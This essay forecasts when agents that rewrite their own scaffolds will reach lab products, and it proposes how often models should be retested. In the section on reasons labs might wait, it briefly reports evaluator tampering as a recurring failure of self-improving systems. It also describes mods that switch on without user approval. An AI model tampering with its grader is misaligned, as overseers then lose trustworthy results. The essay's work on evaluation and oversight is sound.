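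*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) lists the early examples of self-modifying agents. Gödel Agent could change its own logic while running. Two coding agents, SICA (A Self-Improving Coding Agent) and the Darwin Gödel Machine, rewrote their own code. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each new version on coding benchmarks and archives the improved ones.

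*Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) gives a general description of the loop in four stages. The system looks for recurring failures in the records of past runs, proposes a change to the code, tests it on separate tasks, and uses the new version if it passes. The first stage has to separate faults in the scaffold from limits of the model. If the model found the right fix but the editing tool rejected its format, the scaffold is at fault. If every tool worked and the model still got the logic wrong on every attempt, changing the scaffold probably won't help.

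Shah and Kathrotia, who work at Google, started with a coding scaffold of only 142 lines and tested the results on 40 problems from SWE-bench Lite. 凤凰网's *谷歌研究发现AI智能体可自我改进运行框架，成功率提升但整体重写Token成本近10倍* (2026) gives the figures for Gemini 3.8 Flash:

| Method | Problems solved | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Original scaffold | 5.0% | – |
| Added prompt rules only | 2.5% | – |
| One part changed at a time, with tests and a token limit | 40.0% | About 47,000 |
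| Unrestricted rewrite | 42.5% | About 452,000 |

The unrestricted rewrite solved one more problem than the controlled version but cost almost ten times as much. The jump from 5% is less impressive than it looks because the original scaffold was so basic, and a mature product like Claude Code has less room to improve.

In *Self-Harness* (Hu, 2026), three open models each improved a minimal scaffold for themselves without help from a stronger model. Their success rates on held-out tasks rose by 14 to 21 percentage points.

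#### Has it reached a lab product?

The answer depends on the definition. A suitable one for this forecast is a lab product, at least in preview, in which an agent reviews its past runs, changes the code of its own scaffold, tests the change and uses it on later tasks, without a person approving each change. Several releases come close:

| Release | What the agent can change | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
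| "Dreaming" in Claude Managed Agents, May 2026 | Its memory | Changes to code |
| `/verify` in Claude Code | A saved recipe for running the user's app | Changes to the rest of the scaffold |
| Mods in Claude Code, by October 2026 | Code that runs inside the scaffold | A regular review of past runs, with tests |
| Google's Harness², October 2026 | Prompts, guardrails, memory, scripts and more | A product; lasting changes to the starting scaffold |

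SiliconANGLE (2026) reported the launch of dreaming on 6 May. This scheduled process reads an agent's earlier sessions, looks for patterns such as repeated mistakes, and reorganizes the agent's memory. Developers can let it update the memory automatically or review the changes first (Anthropic, *New in Claude Managed Agents*, 2026).

A mod is a Claude Code plugin with hooks written as JavaScript functions. Hooks run at set points in the agent's work, such as after every edit, so a mod can change how the scaffold behaves. Claude can write mods during a session. According to release notes from Anthropic (2026), Claude Code used to ask the user before turning them on. Since 9 November 2026, it has turned them on without asking in auto mode and when the user has bypassed permission checks. The same release let mods make their own tool calls without a permission prompt, although rules that forbid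 an action still apply.

Google published Harness² as research code, not as a product. It runs a task with its basic scaffold, tries two modified versions on the same task, and compares their behaviour to decide which changes to keep, without an answer key. It stores the lessons for later tasks, but each new task starts again from the basic scaffold, according to Le Fil IA's *Google publie en open source Harness2, un framework récursif d'encadrement d'agents* (2026). *Harness²* (2026), a Korean summary, reports gains of up to 11.5 points on one office-work benchmark.

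None of these fully meets the definition. In November 2026, Shah and Kathrotia also classed Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI as scaffolds that people engineer by hand. But anyone who accepts mods as a match would say the affordance has already arrived.

#### The forecast

SICA's paper dates from April 2025. If its code was usable from then, the technique has waited about 20 months.

| Basis for the forecast | Chance of a lab preview by December 2027 |
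|---|---|
| Constant rate, 18-month median | 37% |
| Constant rate, 13-month median | 47% |
| Constant rate, 6-month median | 75% |
| What happened to techniques that had already waited 20 months | 80% (4 of 5) |

The last row is based on browser control, sub-agents, skills, memory and tree search. All but tree search reached a lab product within the following year. Five cases is a very small sample, but skills and memory are the closest comparisons, since both let an agent store something that changes its later work.

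Existing products are a reason to forecast above the constant-rate figures. Dreaming reviews past runs but changes only memory, and mods change code without such a review. Anthropic could meet the definition by connecting the two and adding a test. It already advertises dreaming as a way to build "self-improving agents".

Labs also have reasons to wait. If every customer's scaffold changes itself, faults become harder to reproduce and security reviews go out of date. Shah and Kathrotia list tampering with the evaluator among the recurring failures of such systems, and advise keeping grading scripts and logs in read-only storage that the agent cannot reach. A company would have to build that separation into the product before releasing it.

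A reasonable forecast is 65%, with a range of 45% to 80%. Choosing 65% within that range is a judgement, and it assumes the strict definition. If the definition covered any product that lets Claude change its own scaffold in any lasting way, the forecast would be close to 100%.

### What Latent Space predicted in April 2023

Two weeks after AutoGPT and BabyAGI appeared, Latent Space predicted "AI Agent platforms", "AI Agent fleets" and "AI social networks". It gave no dates, so the predictions can be confirmed but not disproved.

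The prediction about platforms came true first. OpenAI released the Assistants API and custom GPTs seven months later, and Anthropic now hosts whole agents for developers. Latent Space thought the start-up Fixie and the automation company Zapier were well placed, but the labs themselves became major suppliers.

Fleets of agents took longer to appear. Latent Space expected them especially for read-only work, which fits what happened. In April 2025, Claude's Research feature used groups of sub-agents that only searched. Anthropic's *What's new* (2026) records a "fleet of bug-hunting agents" for code review in April 2026. A month later, Claude Code could run dozens to hundreds of sub-agents from a script that Claude writes, and in June sub-agents could start their own sub-agents.

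For social networks, Latent Space suggested something like Subreddit Simulator, a Reddit forum where bots talked to each other. Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in early 2026, is very similar. It developed around OpenClaw and was not a lab product at launch.

Latent Space's timetable for agents was much too slow. Latent Space compared agents in 2023 to self-driving cars in about 2015. It expected people to hand over some of the steering "in the next decade", then the monitoring, and then the job of taking over when something goes wrong. It didn't expect one person to manage many AI systems until the following decade, from about 2033.

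Codex users could run several tasks at once in May 2025, about eight years before that second decade was due to start. Auto mode took over much of the monitoring in 2026, but people still have to step in when something goes wrong, since Claude Code goes back to asking the user after repeated blocks. So individual users began managing many agents before the earlier stages were complete, and while prompt injection, which Latent Space had said agents "must solve", was still a problem. Latent Space had assumed that people would wait until they trusted agents enough.

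### What product dates miss

Forecasts about misuse should start from the date a scaffold is open-sourced, because a skilled attacker doesn't need to wait for a lab to sell the same thing. For example, *Prime Agent* (Karten, Zhang and Thomas, 5 August 2026) announced an open-source coding scaffold that improves itself. With Claude Opus 5, it scored 95.5% on ARC-AGI-3.

Lab products matter more for accidents because apps like Muse reach people who would never install OpenClaw from a terminal. Forecasting a product launch therefore mainly means forecasting how many people will have an affordance and how little they will need to know to use it.

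Labs also use new agents before they sell them. *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents* (Constantin, 2026) reported in June that nearly all of OpenAI's staff had moved from chatbots to agents. Tibo Sottiaux, who leads Codex, said in an interview that OpenAI sometimes has 100 agents contribute to one project over a weekend (龙, *Codex主管Tibo：“清晰的意图表达、架构品味与系统把控力”是AI时代最不可替代的*). He also thought it obvious that a team building a coding agent would use it on its own code. In that sense, Codex already helps rewrite its own scaffold, with OpenAI's engineers in charge.

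Outsiders can't infer from public lags how early this internal use begins. Claude Code was used internally for at most five months before release, but that is one case, and a lab could keep a riskier agent internal for much longer. Forecasts about accidents inside labs need a separate, earlier date, which outsiders can set only if labs disclose what their internal agents can do.

AI systems that write scaffolds could shorten the lag or remove it. In March 2026, Li, Wang and colleagues published *OpenSage*, an open system that lets a model design its own team of sub-agents and write its own tools. They reported that the development kits from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could not let a model design its own team. About ten weeks later, Claude Code could direct sub-agents with a script that Claude had written. That would be the shortest lag in this history for a technique that was public first.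 However, AutoGPT's model could already start other agents in 2023, so OpenSage wasn't the first public version of the general idea.

How much AI agents could speed up deployment depends on whether they can invent new techniques as well as build known ones. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents six days and $3,000 in API credits to work on the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected the results, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents rarely abandoned approaches that weren't working, and both finished with more than half of their API budget unspent. The study covered only two papers, and labs have released stronger models since. It suggests that agents could quickly copy a published scaffolding technique into a product while people still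 supplied most of the new ideas.

Regulation could also delay a release, though probably not everywhere at once. Operator, Instant Checkout and the proactive texts from Dots all started with users in the United States, possibly for commercial as well as legal reasons. A forecast should name a country or region, since a product can launch in one place long before another. Rules for companies have much less effect on code that anyone can already download.

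### Scaffolds that appear after a model is tested

A lab tests a model before release with the scaffolds it has at the time. Better scaffolds may come out a few months later and let the same model do more. In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Bobadilla-Suarez and Suh (2026) therefore argue that audits should track changes to the scaffold as well as the model. They expect a fixed model to reach a limit eventually, but they expect its behavior to change before then. They propose an experiment to test this but have not run it.

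The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, partly addresses this problem. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to run lighter tests at trigger points between full evaluations, and the code mentions affordances as one possible trigger. Full evaluations should use scaffolds and tools equivalent to those the company expects people to use with the model, and should draw out the same capabilities that likely attackers could. Signatories also agree to update their report on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when capabilities and affordances have not changed. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, and Meta refused. The companies choose many of the triggers themselves, so when they test between full evaluations depends heavily on what they count as a significant change.

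The labs' frameworks have differed on when to test. Anthropic's October 2024 policy required a full new assessment after six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and other ways of drawing out a model's abilities. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, aimed to test after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Both companies have since revised these rules. OpenAI's April 2025 framework relies on events and applies to agents that greatly extend what AI can do, including important ones that OpenAI uses only internally, and to changes in deployment that make an earlier test report out of date.

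The lags give a rough way to compare such intervals. Suppose an evaluator tests models at regular intervals with every scaffolding technique then public, and new techniques appear at random times between tests. The evaluator misses a technique if a lab product includes it before the next test.

| Time between tests | Missed, all 13 techniques that were public first | Missed, the three from 2025 |
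|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0% | 0% |
| 6 months | 6% | 17% |
| 12 months | 19% | 47% |

Testing once a year is too slow if recent lags are typical. Testing every six months would have been adequate for most of the older techniques, but every three months is safer now. These figures optimistically assume that evaluators notice every important technique and can build it into their tests. Because a full evaluation every three months would be expensive, a lab could run a smaller set of automated tests each quarter and a full evaluation twice a year, or sooner if the smaller tests show a large change.

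Each round of testing should include more than one scaffold. To find a model's maximum capability, Gundlach and colleagues recommend running it in several scaffolds and taking the best result. Testing with only the lab's own scaffold could miss what the model can do in an outside one. For example, Pi, an outside scaffold, did better than both Claude Code and Codex on hard command-line tasks.

Regular tests still miss techniques that start inside a lab, because those can already be in a product on the day they become public. A new affordance therefore needs a test before release, even if no regular test is due. Labs change scaffolds too often to run a full evaluation each time. Claude Code had at least 20 releases in the four weeks to 10 November 2026, and the change that let mods turn on without approval was one line in a list of more than 20 changes. A practical rule would be to retest whenever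 a release removes an approval step, opens a new connection to the outside world or lets an agent change more of its own software.

Agents that rewrite their own scaffold would make even this rule hard to apply, because each customer could have a different version that no evaluator has seen. Evaluators could still test the parts the agent cannot edit, such as network limits, forbidden actions and logs of its actions.
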